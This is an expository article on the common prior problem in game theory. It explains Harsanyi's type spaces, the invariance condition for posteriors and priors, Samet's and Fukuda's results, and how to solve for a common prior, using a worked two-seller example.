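# The invariance condition and the test for a common prior in type spaces

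## Type spaces, posteriors and the question of a common prior

A type space is a mathematical model of what several agents believe about the world and about one another's beliefs. Economists and game theorists use type spaces to study price competition, bargaining, trade and other situations in which people hold private information. A common prior for a type space is a single probability distribution that could have produced everyone's present beliefs if each agent had started from it, learned something privately, and conditioned on what she learned. Applied work mostly assumes that a common prior exists. Some type spaces have none, though, and several methods can determine from the agents' present beliefs alone whether a given type space has one.

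These tests use the invariance condition. A distribution satisfies this condition for an agent if the probability it assigns to each event equals the average of the agent's posterior probabilities for that event, weighted by the same distribution. A common prior satisfies the condition for every agent.

### Harsanyi's types

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, introduced types to deal with games whose players lack full information about the rules, including one another's payoffs. One of his examples is a market with two sellers, here called Anna and Ben, who do not know each other's costs. Anna's best price depends on Ben's price, which depends on his costs, so she needs a belief about his costs. But Ben's price also depends on what he believes about her costs, so she needs a belief about his belief, then a belief about his belief about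 her belief, and so on without end.

Beliefs become more complicated with each order. Anna's first-order belief is a probability distribution over the payoff functions Ben might have. Her second-order belief is a probability distribution over the first-order distributions Ben might hold. With n players, each player needs n − 1 expectations of the first order and (n − 1)² of the second. Robert Aumann had already shown how to define distributions over distributions properly, but Harsanyi thought that any model built from them would still be "extremely complicated and cumbersome".

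His solution was to combine everything that matters about a player (her costs, her finances, what she believes about the others) and to call each possible combination a type of that player. Each player knows her own type and has a probability distribution over the types of the others. This is enough, because the others' beliefs are already part of their types. Anyone who knows Anna's probabilities for Ben's types, and the beliefs that go with each of those types, can work out what Anna believes about Ben's beliefs, and can continue to any higher order. Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, call this an implicit description of beliefs, whereas an explicit one lists the whole hierarchy. With an implicit description, a particular type space may leave out types that the players could have had. But Heifetz and Samet proved that there is a universal type space, into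 which every other type space maps in exactly one way, so in principle the modeller loses no generality.

Harsanyi then wanted to turn the game into one that existing theory could handle. Imagine that before play begins a lottery draws a type for every player from a joint distribution R*, which he called the basic probability distribution. Everybody knows R*, and each player sees only her own type. Now all the players know the rules, and what they lack is only sight of the whole draw, a kind of ignorance that game theorists already knew how to treat. For the new game to be a fair substitute for the old one, every player must hold the same probabilities in both:

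R_i(others' types | own type) = R*(others' types | own type), for every player i.

The left side of the equation gives player i's actual beliefs, and the right side gives the conditional probabilities derived from the lottery. Harsanyi asked whether, for every possible choice of beliefs, there is an R* that satisfies the equation, and the answer is no. His 1968 paper *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* distinguishes consistent games, in which a basic probability distribution yields all the players' beliefs as conditional probabilities, from inconsistent games, in which no such distribution exists. It also proves that the distribution in a consistent game is essentially unique, and recommends consistent models unless there is a special reason to use another kind.

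An inconsistent game has no single lottery that all the players could regard as the source of their beliefs, but it can still be analysed. The game theorist Reinhard Selten suggested to Harsanyi treating each type of each player as a separate player, with a lottery afterwards to pick which of them are active. Harsanyi noted that this construction works whether or not R* exists.

### States, cells and types

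Most later work on the question uses a somewhat more general model, which goes back to *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976). A state is a full description of how things are, including what each agent believes, and an event is a set of states. The states can form any set, whereas in Harsanyi's model they are all the combinations of the players' types.

Suppose that Anna's costs may be low or high, and Ben's likewise. That makes four states. In state 1 both sellers have low costs, in state 2 Anna's are low and Ben's high, in state 3 Anna's are high and Ben's low, and in state 4 both are high. (The costs are only there to make the numbers easier to hold in mind. None of the mathematics depends on them.)

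Each agent's information is a partition of the states into cells, with every state in exactly one cell. An agent can tell two states apart exactly when they are in different cells. Anna knows her own costs and nothing about Ben's, so her cells are {1,2} and {3,4}. Ben's cells are {1,3} and {2,4}. An agent knows an event at a state when her cell containing that state lies entirely inside the event.

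An agent's type at a state is the probability distribution over states that she holds there, and her type function assigns a type to each state. Samet (1998), in *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors*, puts two conditions on this function. At every state, the agent gives probability one to the cell she is in, and she has the same type at every state of that cell. Together, these conditions make her certain of her own type. Samet also assumes that at each state she gives that state positive probability, and his main results need this assumption. The example meets all three conditions.

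A type space is the set of states together with every agent's partition and type function. When there are finitely many states, one can write agent i's type function as a square matrix M_i, called the type matrix, whose row for each state is her type at that state.

In the example, Anna with low costs gives probability 2/3 to state 1 and 1/3 to state 2. With high costs she gives 1/4 to state 3 and 3/4 to state 4. Ben with low costs gives 4/5 to state 1 and 1/5 to state 3. The example has two versions, which differ in Ben's beliefs when his costs are high. In the first he gives 2/5 to state 2 and 3/5 to state 4, which makes the example consistent, and in the second he gives 1/2 to each, which makes it inconsistent. Each of the last three columns below, read from top to bottom, is a type matrix.

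| State | M_A (Anna) | M_B (Ben), consistent version | M_B (Ben), inconsistent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3, 1/3, 0, 0 | 4/5, 0, 1/5, 0 | 4/5, 0, 1/5, 0 |
| 2 | 2/3, 1/3, 0, 0 | 0, 2/5, 0, 3/5 | 0, 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 4/5, 0, 1/5, 0 | 4/5, 0, 1/5, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0, 2/5, 0, 3/5 | 0, 1/2, 0, 1/2 |

Rows repeat because an agent's type is the same throughout a cell. The zeros are the states that she can rule out.

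The two matrices determine the whole infinite hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. In state 1 of the consistent version, for example, Anna gives probability 2/3 to Ben having low costs, in which case he gives 4/5 to her costs being low, and probability 1/3 to Ben having high costs, in which case he gives 2/5 to her costs being low. This is her second-order belief, and it can be read from one row of her matrix and two rows of his.

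### Common knowledge and components

An event is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on at every further level. This is much stronger than everyone knowing it. Suppose the true state is 1, and take the event {1,2,3}, that at least one seller has low costs. Anna and Ben each know this event because their own costs are low. But Anna cannot rule out state 2, where Ben's cell would be {2,4} and he could not rule out that both of them have high costs. So Anna does not know that Ben knows the event, and it is not common knowledge.

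Aumann showed how to check all the levels at once. A state is reachable from the true one if a series of steps leads to it, each between two states in the same cell of some agent's partition. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains every reachable state. The sets of mutually reachable states form a partition called the meet, which is the finest partition coarser than or equal to each agent's. Its elements are the components of the type space, and each is a minimal non-empty event that is common knowledge whenever it occurs.

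In the example, Anna's cells join state 1 to state 2 and state 3 to state 4, and Ben's join 2 to 4. Every state is therefore reachable from every other, so the whole space is the only component and the only event that can be common knowledge. If Ben had the same cells as Anna, there would be two components, {1,2} and {3,4}, and it would always be common knowledge which of them contains the true state.

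All this seems to assume that the agents know one another's partitions, as Aumann acknowledged. He argued that the assumption involves no loss of generality, because a full description of a state already includes how each person gets her information in it.

### From posteriors back to a prior

A prior for an agent is a probability distribution p over the states that gives back her types by conditioning. For each of her cells to which p gives positive probability, her type there must equal p conditioned on the cell. One can also write this without any division, as Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, do:

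p(state) = p(cell) × (probability that her type in the cell gives the state).

Harsanyi pointed out that his own equation, written in this form, still makes sense when the cell has probability zero. The equation then requires only that each state in the cell also have prior probability zero, and it doesn't restrict the agent's type there.

A common prior is a single distribution that is a prior for every agent. Finding a prior for one agent is easy, but finding one that suits both Anna and Ben is harder. The distribution (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0) is a prior for Anna because it matches her type on {1,2} and gives {3,4} no weight, so her beliefs there do not matter. It is not a prior for Ben, because conditioned on his cell {1,3} it puts all the probability on state 1, whereas Ben gives 1/5 to state 3. *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (Hellman and Pintér, 2025) builds on a strand of the literature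 in which a common prior must also have full support, meaning that it gives every type of every agent positive probability.

Aumann assumes that two people share a prior distribution p, gives each a partition, and computes their later beliefs by conditioning. Samet instead starts from the agents' current types and looks for a prior. He asks how one can tell from people's beliefs that they have a common prior, and whether one can construct the prior from those beliefs in a meaningful way. The usual terminology slightly obscures this difference. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024), like much of the literature, also calls an agent's type function her "posterior", even though no one has assumed a prior at that point. A type space that has a common prior is still called consistent, which is Harsanyi's term, and one that does not is called inconsistent.

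One reason to work backwards from posteriors to a prior is that there was often no earlier period in which the agents held the prior. Lehrer and Samet (2014), in *Belief consistency and trade consistency*, explain consistency in terms of such a period, before the agents' information diverged. But a seller normally knows her own costs from the start, and Harsanyi himself called it unrealistic to suppose that a player exists for a while before learning her type. Battigalli's lecture slides *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* (2023) describe the whole earlier stage, with its random draw and its signals, as a metaphor. If it is one, the assumption of a common prior must be a condition on the agents' present beliefs.

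Inspecting the matrices in this example does not show whether a common prior exists. The two versions differ only in what Ben believes when his costs are high. In both, every row of every matrix is a probability distribution, and each agent is certain of his or her own type. An even split between states 2 and 4 rules out a common prior, even though it looks, if anything, like the more harmless choice.

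Counting free numbers shows that some possible beliefs for Anna and Ben have no common prior. Anna's types involve one free number in each of her two cells, and so do Ben's, which makes four. A distribution over four states has only three, since the probabilities must add up to one. Hellman and Samet turned this kind of counting into a theorem about finite type spaces with a single component. With N agents and S states, the agents can have at most (N − 1)S + 1 cells in total. If they have that many, every possible assignment of types has a common prior. If they have fewer, the assignments with a common prior are so sparse that an arbitrarily small change in one agent's beliefs can eliminate the common prior.

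Anna and Ben have four cells in total and the maximum is five, so a common prior is the exception, and whether one exists depends on the exact probabilities in their beliefs. If Ben could also find out Anna's costs when his own are high, his cell {2,4} would split in two and the total would reach five. Any beliefs the two sellers held in their remaining cells would then fit some common prior.

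## What the invariance condition says about one agent

A common prior has to satisfy the invariance condition for every agent at once, but it is easier to start with Anna alone. Write t(ω) for her type at state ω, and t(ω)(E) for the probability that this type gives to an event E. A distribution p over the states is invariant for her if, for every event E,

p(E) = Σ p(ω) · t(ω)(E), where the sum runs over all states ω.

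The right side is her average posterior probability of E, with weights taken from p. If there are too many states to add up one by one, an integral replaces the sum, and most authors then write μ instead of p:

μ(E) = ∫ t(ω)(E) dμ(ω).

A finite space allows a shorter form. It is enough to check the events that contain a single state, because the probability of a larger event is a sum of these. If one writes p as a row of numbers, all the checks together amount to one matrix equation, in which M is her type matrix:

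pM = p.

The distribution p = (1/3, 1/6, 1/8, 3/8) puts half of the probability on each of Anna's cells. Let E = {1,3} be the event that Ben's costs are low. Anna gives E probability 2/3 when her own costs are low and 1/4 when they are high, so her average posterior under p is 1/2 · 2/3 + 1/2 · 1/4 = 11/24. This equals the probability of E under p, 1/3 + 1/8 = 11/24. The same equality holds for every other event, so p is invariant for Anna. The uniform distribution (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) is not invariant for her. It also puts half of the probability on each cell, so her average posterior for E is again 11/24, but it gives E probability 1/2.

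The distribution p appears on both sides of the equation, as the weights in the average and as the result. An invariant distribution is therefore a fixed point of the averaging, and someone who knows only Anna's types has to solve for p.

The name comes from the theory of Markov chains, which are processes that jump at random from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Samet (1999), in *Bayesianism without learning*, points out that a type function has the form of a rule for such jumps. Under Anna's rule, a chain in state 1 stays there with probability 2/3 and goes to state 2 with probability 1/3. If p gives the probability that the chain is in each state now, pM gives those probabilities after one jump, and p is invariant if the two are equal.

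The jumps are only a way to picture the equation, since nothing in the type space moves. Anna gives no probability to states outside her cell, so a chain that starts in {1,2} or {3,4} stays in that cell. A jump therefore keeps each cell's total probability the same and spreads it within the cell in the proportions of her type. Starting from the uniform distribution, one jump leads to (1/3, 1/6, 1/8, 3/8), and further jumps change nothing.

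### Why conditioning guarantees invariance

Suppose that Anna really did start with a prior p and reached her present beliefs by conditioning on what she learned. Let T(ω) be the set of states in which she has the same type as at ω. In the four-state example these sets are just her two cells. Conditioning then means that

t(ω)(E) = p(E | T(ω)) for every event E, at every state ω where p(T(ω)) is positive.

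To derive invariance from this, Samet multiplies both sides by p(ω) and sums over the states. The left side becomes the agent's average posterior for E. On the right, the states in each set T have the same conditional probability, p(E | T), and their weights add up to p(T), so the sum is Σ p(E | T) · p(T), with one term for each T. This equals p(E) by the law of total probability.

In the example, Anna's probability that Ben has low costs starts at 11/24. It then rises by 5/24 to 2/3 or falls by 5/24 to 1/4, and p gives each of these outcomes probability 1/2, so the expected change is zero. Invariance requires this but doesn't limit how far her probability may move.

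In Aumann's model, then, the condition is an identity, so there is no point in checking it. It can fail only if the model starts with the posteriors instead of deriving them from a prior.

### From invariance back to conditioning

To be useful as a test, the condition must also work in the other direction. If p is invariant for Anna, conditioning p on her information must give back her types. It does if she is certain of her own type, meaning that at each state ω she gives probability one to T(ω). The proof for countably many states is short and also shows why this certainty is necessary.

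Fix a state ω with positive probability, and apply the invariance condition to the event E ∩ T(ω), that E happens and Anna has the type she has at ω:

p(E ∩ T(ω)) = Σ p(ω′) · t(ω′)(E ∩ T(ω)), where the sum runs over all states ω′.

The states ω′ inside T(ω) and those outside it contribute differently. At a state inside, her type is t(ω). She is certain of T(ω) there, so restricting E to T(ω) costs nothing, and the term is p(ω′) · t(ω)(E). At a state outside, she has some other type and is certain that she has it. She then gives T(ω) probability zero, and the term vanishes. What remains is

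p(E ∩ T(ω)) = p(T(ω)) · t(ω)(E),

and dividing by p(T(ω)) gives the formula for conditioning.

The argument uses certainty twice. At states in T(ω), the agent assigns probability 1 to T(ω), and at all other states she assigns it probability 0. Without certainty, the agent's beliefs may not come from conditioning an invariant distribution on T(ω).

### An invariant distribution that is not a prior

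*Looking Backwards, Looking Inwards* (Samet 1996) gives an example with one agent and two states. In state 1 the agent's type is (1/3, 2/3), and in state 2 it is (2/3, 1/3). The distribution (1/2, 1/2) is invariant, because the average posterior for state 1 is 1/2 · 1/3 + 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/2, and the same holds for state 2.

But (1/2, 1/2) does not produce these types by conditioning. The agent has a different type in each state, so T(1) contains only state 1, and conditioning on it gives (1, 0) instead of (1/3, 2/3). No other event gives (1/3, 2/3) either, because a two-state space has only three non-empty events, and conditioning (1/2, 1/2) on them gives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2).

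The agent in this example is not certain of her type. In state 1 she assigns probability 1/3 to having the type she actually has. The Markov chain therefore keeps jumping between the two types, and (1/2, 1/2) is the distribution that these jumps leave unchanged.

She also thinks state 2 is more likely exactly when the true state is 1, and state 1 is more likely exactly when the true state is 2. Invariance doesn't rule this out, because it only compares averages, and her two mistakes cancel. Testing whether her beliefs could have come from a prior therefore also requires checking which state is true when she holds a particular belief.

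### Questions about future beliefs

Samet turned this thought into a definition. We might ask John to suppose that next month he will think it at least 30% likely that Clinton completes a full term, and at least 80% likely that Saddam Hussein rules until 2010. On that supposition, does he agree now that these probabilities are at least 30% and 80%? He should, because in supposing that he will hold those beliefs he puts himself in the position of someone who holds them.

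To state the requirement exactly, write Bᵃ(E) for the event that the agent's posterior for E is at least a. For any events E and F and any numbers a and b, the prior must then satisfy

p(E | Bᵃ(E) ∩ Bᵇ(F)) ≥ a, whenever the conditional probability is defined.

In the 1996 paper, Samet defines a prior as Bayesian if it meets this requirement for any finite number of events at once. He then proves that a prior is Bayesian exactly when it is invariant and the agent is almost surely certain of her own type, meaning that the states in which she lacks this certainty have a total prior probability of zero. The 1999 paper instead defines a Bayesian model by certainty and invariance, and proves that the requirement about questions is equivalent. It also shows that questions about two events are enough.

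Questions of this kind force an agent to be certain of her type. Suppose she is not. Then for some event F and numbers a and r, with r positive, there is a positive prior probability that she gives F at least a and also gives at least r to N, the event that she doesn't give F at least a. Given that she will give F at least a and N at least r, does she now give N at least r? She can't, because N is impossible if she gives F at least a, so its conditional probability is zero.

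Deriving invariance from the questions takes a different argument, which uses only one event at a time. Samet divides the range of possible posteriors for E into narrow bands. If the agent's posterior falls between 0.40 and 0.41, for example, the prior probability of E given that fact must lie in the same band, and so must her average posterior there. Over all the bands, the prior probability of E and her average posterior can then differ by at most the width of one band. Since the bands can be made arbitrarily narrow, the two must be equal.

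Questions about single events therefore guarantee invariance, but Samet observes that they don't guarantee certainty of one's type. His three-state example of this contains a mistake. The prior is uniform and the types are (0, 1/2, 1/2), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2, 0). The agent gives state 1 probability 1/2 in states 2 and 3, but the prior probability of state 1, given that the true state is 2 or 3, is zero, so she fails a question about a single event.

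Moving the zeros fixes the example for single events. Let the types be (1/2, 1/2, 0) in state 1, (0, 1/2, 1/2) in state 2 and (1/2, 0, 1/2) in state 3, again with a uniform prior. The agent now gives state 1 probability 1/2 in states 1 and 3, and the prior probability of state 1 conditional on those two states is also 1/2. The two probabilities also agree for every other single event. But she is never certain of her type, and this shows when we condition on her probabilities for two events. She gives state 1 and state 2 probability 1/2 each only in state 1, and conditional on state 1, the prior probability of state 2 is zero.

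Samet interprets the theorem to mean that the cells of an agent's partition record only her certainty about what she now believes, and that this certainty results from the change in her beliefs rather than causing it. The theorem supports this reading because the definition by questions implies the whole structure of partition and conditioning without referring to learning. Economists usually describe the cells as signals the agent has observed or facts she has learned. Critics of this picture object that people often change their minds without learning any fact they could name. For example, someone may talk to a stranger for a few minutes and trust him much less afterwards, just from the impression he made.

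This seems right as far as the mathematics goes. The theorem guarantees that there is an event the agent could have conditioned on, namely that she holds the beliefs she holds, but it doesn't establish how she came to hold them.

After deriving his results, Samet learned that the philosopher Haim Gaifman had already proved very similar ones in *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities*, a 1986 conference paper published in a book in 1988. Gaifman compares an agent's probabilities with an expert's, while Samet compares an agent's earlier and later beliefs. Gaifman also needed a way to treat statements about probabilities as events. Without knowing Harsanyi's work, he arrived at the same solution, a space in which beliefs vary from state to state.

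### The reflection principle

The invariance condition is closely related to the reflection principle in philosophy, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 as a norm for a person's current credences, or degrees of belief. In Briggs's rough formulation in *Distorted Reflection*, a person's current credence in any proposition should equal her expected future credence in it. This is the invariance condition, with her current credences as p and her possible future credences as the types.

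Spohn (2023) states a stronger version, which conditions on the whole of the later belief. Given that your posterior will be P₁, your present probability for a proposition A should be P₁(A). The principle covers only propositions about the world, not those about your own credences. Without this restriction, certainty of your type would follow immediately. A could be the proposition that your posterior is P₁, which has probability one given itself, so P₁ would have to give it probability one too.

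The same distinction matters for Samet's disagreement with the philosopher Patrick Maher, who concluded in 1993 that a person's beliefs can shift in accordance with reflection even if there is no proposition she could have conditioned on to reach them. Samet replies that this conclusion needs at least some restriction. If the model includes propositions about the person's own beliefs, she could have conditioned on the proposition that she has the new beliefs. Maher's conclusion can still hold in a model that describes only the outside world.

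Briggs notes that reflection faces many apparent counterexamples. The derivation from conditioning assumes that later beliefs come from earlier ones by conditioning on something true. People can often foresee that theirs won't, which suggests looking for counterexamples in those cases. For example, someone who expects to be overconfident after a few drinks tonight has no reason to be more confident now.

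Such cases are a problem for reflection as a norm, which applies to somebody who has a prior and looks ahead. They are much less of a problem for invariance as a test on a type space, because the test doesn't require that anyone ever had a prior.

### Events of probability zero

The proof that invariance implies conditioning divides by p(T(ω)), which is often zero in an uncountable space. Suppose Anna's costs can be any number between 0 and 1, and the prior is uniform over this range. Each exact cost level then has probability zero, and so does each set T(ω). The formula t(ω)(E) = μ(E | T(ω)) is undefined at every state, so it can't define a prior. The integral form of the invariance condition still makes sense, so Samet adopts it for the general case.

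Hellman and Pintér define an agent's priors by an equation that looks more demanding. For every event E, and every event F that the agent knows whenever it happens, they require

μ(E ∩ F) = ∫_F t(ω)(E) dμ(ω), where the integral runs only over the states in F.

If F is the whole space, this is the invariance condition. If F is a single cell, the type is constant over it and comes out of the integral, which gives μ(E ∩ cell) = μ(cell) × (the type's probability for E). This is Hellman and Samet's division-free equation, applied to events. When single cells have probability zero, F can still be a larger event, such as the event that Anna's costs are below 0.3.

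The two requirements are equivalent for an agent who is certain of what she knows. When we apply invariance to E ∩ F, we integrate her probability for E ∩ F over the whole space. That probability is zero at states outside F. At states inside F she gives F probability one, so it equals her probability for E. The integral over the whole space therefore equals the integral of her probability for E over F.

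The equation fails in Samet's two-state example, as it should. Suppose the agent is meant to know her type, and therefore the state. Let E and F both be the event that the state is 1. The left side is then 1/2, and the right side is 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/6.

### All the priors of one agent

In a finite space one can describe every prior of an agent at a glance. Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, observes that they are exactly the weighted averages of her types, a set that mathematicians call the convex hull of the types. Anna has two types, so her priors are

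p = λ · (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0) + (1 − λ) · (0, 0, 1/4, 3/4), for any λ from 0 to 1.

Here λ is the prior probability that her costs are low. Setting λ = 1/2 gives the distribution (1/3, 1/6, 1/8, 3/8) from the start of this section.

Every such average of Anna's types is a prior for her, because conditioning it on either cell removes the other type and rescales the remaining one to total probability 1. Conversely, any prior for Anna must be proportional to her type on each of the cells {1,2} and {3,4}, so it is an average of her types, weighted by the probabilities of the cells. Her present beliefs determine the proportions inside each cell but don't restrict the weights of the cells.

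A single agent in a finite type space therefore always passes the test, because each of her types is a prior for her.

The convex hull also gives a geometric picture of a common prior. The distributions over four states form a tetrahedron whose corners each give probability one to a single state. Anna's low-cost type lies on the edge between corners 1 and 2, her high-cost type lies on the edge between corners 3 and 4, and her priors form the line segment between these two points. Ben's priors form another segment, from the edge between corners 1 and 3 to the edge between corners 2 and 4. A common prior is a point where the segments meet. Two segments in three-dimensional space usually do not meet, which fits the earlier count of free numbers.

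The description depends on the agent being certain of its own type, as the converse proof did. Any invariant distribution is a weighted average of the types, because p = pM. But when the agent isn't certain of its type, not every weighted average is invariant. In the two-state example, the type (1/3, 2/3) is trivially an average of the types, but one jump of the chain turns it into (5/9, 4/9). The only invariant distribution there is (1/2, 1/2).

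### Agents without full introspection

So far, we have either assumed that an agent's information forms a partition or derived a partition from her certainty about her beliefs. Some economists and logicians want to model people who are less aware of their own minds, such as someone who doesn't know a fact and doesn't know that she doesn't know it. They usually do this with information sets that overlap instead of forming a partition. *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets* (Fukuda, 2019) shows that the invariance condition severely restricts such models.

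Fukuda starts with a prior, a type at each state, and an information set P(ω), which contains the states that the agent considers possible at ω. He doesn't assume that the information sets form a partition, or even that P(ω) contains ω. He only assumes that each has positive prior probability. Besides invariance, he imposes two links between what the agent considers possible and the probabilities she assigns:

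- Entailment: at every state, she gives probability one to her information set P(ω).
- Self-Evidence: if she considers a state possible, then her type in that state is the same as her actual type. (Fukuda's own formulation is weaker, but comes to the same thing when her probabilities add up in the normal way.)

When the types are ordinary probability measures, these conditions imply that the information sets almost surely form a partition, and that each posterior is the prior conditioned on the information set. By Self-Evidence, P(ω) lies inside T(ω), the set of states where she has her actual type. By Entailment, she gives P(ω) probability one, so she also gives T(ω) probability one, which means she is certain of her type. Invariance then implies that her posterior is the prior conditioned on T(ω). Since this posterior gives P(ω) probability one, the part of T(ω) outside P(ω) has prior probability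 zero, so conditioning on either set gives the same result.

If there are countably many states and each has positive prior probability, we can drop the words "almost surely". The information sets are then exactly the sets T(ω). The agent knows only true things, knows what she knows and knows what she doesn't know. She is also certain of an event exactly when she knows it.

Invariance can fail when an agent's information sets overlap. Suppose Anna notices when her phone rings but doesn't notice when it is silent. If the phone rings, she considers only ringing possible. If it doesn't, she considers both ringing and silence possible. Let the prior probability of ringing be r, and let her condition on her information set. Her posterior for ringing is then 1 if the phone rings and r if it doesn't, so its average is r · 1 + (1 − r) · r, which exceeds r by r(1 − r). With r = 1/2, her average posterior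 is 3/4. She can predict that she will, on average, become more confident that the phone is ringing, so invariance fails.

Her beliefs also violate Self-Evidence, because in silence she considers it possible that she is in a state where she would be certain of ringing. If the modeller instead keeps both links, Anna must have the same type in silence as when the phone rings, and that type is certain of ringing. Her average posterior for ringing is then 1, so by invariance the prior probability of ringing must also be 1. The information sets still overlap, but only because of a state with prior probability zero.

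In uncountable spaces, the exception for sets of probability zero can allow larger failures of introspection. Fukuda gives an example in which the agent thinks about a random number between 0 and 1. Her probabilities are always uniform, so they are perfectly introspective. If the number is rational or at least 1/2, she considers only irrational numbers possible. If it is an irrational number below 1/2, she considers every number possible. These two information sets differ only by the rational numbers, which have total probability zero, and all of Fukuda's conditions hold. Yet the belief that her information sets define is not introspective, because with probability 1/2 she believes that the number is irrational without believing that she believes it.

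By Fukuda's result, an agent in an ordinary countable model where every state has positive probability can therefore have real gaps in her self-knowledge only if the modeller gives up invariance, Entailment, Self-Evidence, or the assumption that her probabilities are additive. Without invariance, the agent's evaluation of a decision beforehand can conflict with her evaluation afterwards. Fukuda also mentions the alternative of using several state spaces, some more detailed than others. An agent's beliefs can then satisfy invariance within each space, even though she is unaware of things that only the more detailed spaces describe.

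The result also affects research that isn't about self-knowledge. Game theorists sometimes study what follows if the players commonly believe, rather than commonly know, that everyone is rational, because this allows for false beliefs. In a countable model that satisfies Fukuda's conditions and gives every state positive probability, common belief is the same as common knowledge.

Dropping the links while keeping invariance creates a different problem, because a distribution can then be invariant for every agent without being a common prior. Suppose that Anna and Ben both had the types of Samet's two-state agent. The distribution (1/2, 1/2) would be invariant for both of them, so someone who solved pM = p for each seller might take it for a common prior. But neither seller could have reached these beliefs by conditioning that distribution or any other. The equations identify a common prior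 only if every agent is certain of her own type, as Anna and Ben are in the four-state example.

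## Solving for a common prior in a finite space

In a finite space, the condition pM_i = p for every agent i is a finite list of linear equations, so one can test for a common prior by trying to solve them. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) presents the problem in this form. One of its examples has five states and leads to five equations in five unknowns, whose only solution is (2/8, 1/8, 1/8, 2/8, 2/8). In another, the beliefs of three people require p_a = p_b, p_b = p_c and p_a = 3p_c. Any two of these equations have a solution in positive numbers, but all three together do not.

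With pencil and paper, it is easier to work with the agents' types than with the full matrices:

1. Split the space into its components and treat each one separately.
2. List each agent's distinct types in the component.
3. Write each agent's priors as weighted averages of her types, with unknown weights that are at least zero and add up to one.
4. Set the agents' expressions equal at every state and solve for the weights.
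5. Check the resulting p by computing pM_i for each agent separately.

### The two sellers

Anna and Ben's four states form a single component, and each seller has two types. Let a be the weight on Anna's low-cost type and b the weight on Ben's. Their priors then give the four states these probabilities:

| State | Anna | Ben, consistent version | Ben, inconsistent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2a/3 | 4b/5 | 4b/5 |
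| 2 | a/3 | 2(1 − b)/5 | (1 − b)/2 |
| 3 | (1 − a)/4 | b/5 | b/5 |
| 4 | 3(1 − a)/4 | 3(1 − b)/5 | (1 − b)/2 |

In the consistent version, state 1 requires a = 6b/5 and state 3 requires 1 − a = 4b/5. Adding the two equations gives 1 = 2b, so b = 0.5 and a = 0.6. These weights also have to work at the other two states, and they do: both sellers' expressions equal 0.2 at state 2 and 0.3 at state 4. The common prior is therefore

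p = (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3).

Anna's low-cost cell {1,2} has probability 0.6 under p, and her type there divides this 2 to 1, into 0.4 and 0.2. Her other cell has probability 0.4, which her type there divides 1 to 3, into 0.1 and 0.3. These four numbers are the entries of p, so pM_A = p. Ben's cells have probability 0.5 each, and his types divide them 4 to 1 and 2 to 3. This gives the same four numbers, so pM_B = p too. Under this prior the sellers' costs are positively correlated. Both are low with probability 0.4, but if the costs were independent, this probability would be 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3.

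In the inconsistent version, state 1 still requires a = 6b/5, but state 2 requires a/3 = (1 − b)/2. The only solution is a = 2/3 and b = 5/9. With these weights, Anna's expression at state 3 is 1/12 but Ben's is 1/9, so there is no common prior.

Comparing the types two at a time would not have revealed this. Each of Anna's types shares only one state with each of Ben's, and if both condition on that state, both give it probability one. Biesel, McSwiggen and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors*, study this situation in general. They start with several probability distributions, each defined on its own set of possibilities, and ask whether conditioning a single distribution could produce them all. In one of their examples, three people are trying to identify a metal:

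- The first gives platinum 0.2, aluminium 0.5 and iron 0.3.
- The second gives iron 0.2, copper 0.5 and bismuth 0.3.
- The third gives bismuth 0.2, gold 0.5 and platinum 0.3.

Any two of them have only one metal in common, so no two of them conflict. But a common prior would have to make bismuth more likely than iron, iron more likely than platinum, and platinum more likely than bismuth, which is impossible.

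Biesel and colleagues prove that whether pairwise checks are enough depends on how the sets of possibilities overlap. In a figure of the overlaps, each distribution is a point, a line joins any two that overlap, and a filled triangle joins any three that all overlap at once. An overlap counts only if each distribution involved gives it positive probability. If the figure has no hole that a loop can surround, agreement between every pair guarantees a shared prior. If it has such a hole, some beliefs with that pattern of overlaps agree in pairs but have no shared prior. The sellers' four types form an empty ring, because each of Anna's two types overlaps with both of Ben's but no three types overlap. One therefore has to solve for all the weights together.

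### The equations for a computer

For a larger space, one can skip the weights and give a computer the equations for p directly. With I for the identity matrix, the task is to find a p such that

p(M_i − I) = 0 for every agent i, p ≥ 0, and the entries of p add up to one.

Mathematicians call this a linear feasibility problem, and standard software for linear programming can solve it.

The condition p ≥ 0 is unnecessary for deciding whether a common prior exists. Suppose p solves the equations but has some negative entries. On each cell, p is a multiple of the agent's type there, so its non-zero entries in that cell all have the same sign. Replacing every entry with its absolute value keeps the proportions within each cell, so the result still solves the equations. Dividing it by its total gives a common prior. Therefore, a common prior exists exactly when the equations have a non-zero solution,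 which we can check by Gaussian elimination.

In *Computing a Common Prior*, E.-Nagy and Pintér (2023) replace each agent's set of priors with the larger flat space that her types span, in which weights may be negative as long as they add up to one, and ask whether these spaces intersect. They conclude that computing a common prior, or a bet that rules one out, is strongly polynomial, which roughly means that the number of arithmetic steps grows no faster than some power of the size of the type space, however many digits the probabilities have.

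Biesel and colleagues, however, think that deciding whether a shared prior exists is probably NP-hard in general, which would make a fast method for all cases very unlikely. The two views are compatible if the hard cases are spaces with a short description but very many states, such as all combinations of values of a hundred variables. When the states are few enough to list, the linear system is easy to solve.

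Step 5 says to check each agent separately because a tempting shortcut, multiplying the matrices first, gives wrong answers. In the inconsistent version, take

q = (44/105, 25/105, 11/105, 25/105).

This distribution satisfies qM_A M_B = q. But it isn't a prior for Anna, because multiplying it by her matrix gives qM_A = (46/105, 23/105, 9/105, 27/105). Multiplying by Ben's matrix then changes this back to q. Such an equation always has a solution, since the product of the matrices also describes a Markov chain, and every finite Markov chain has an invariant distribution.

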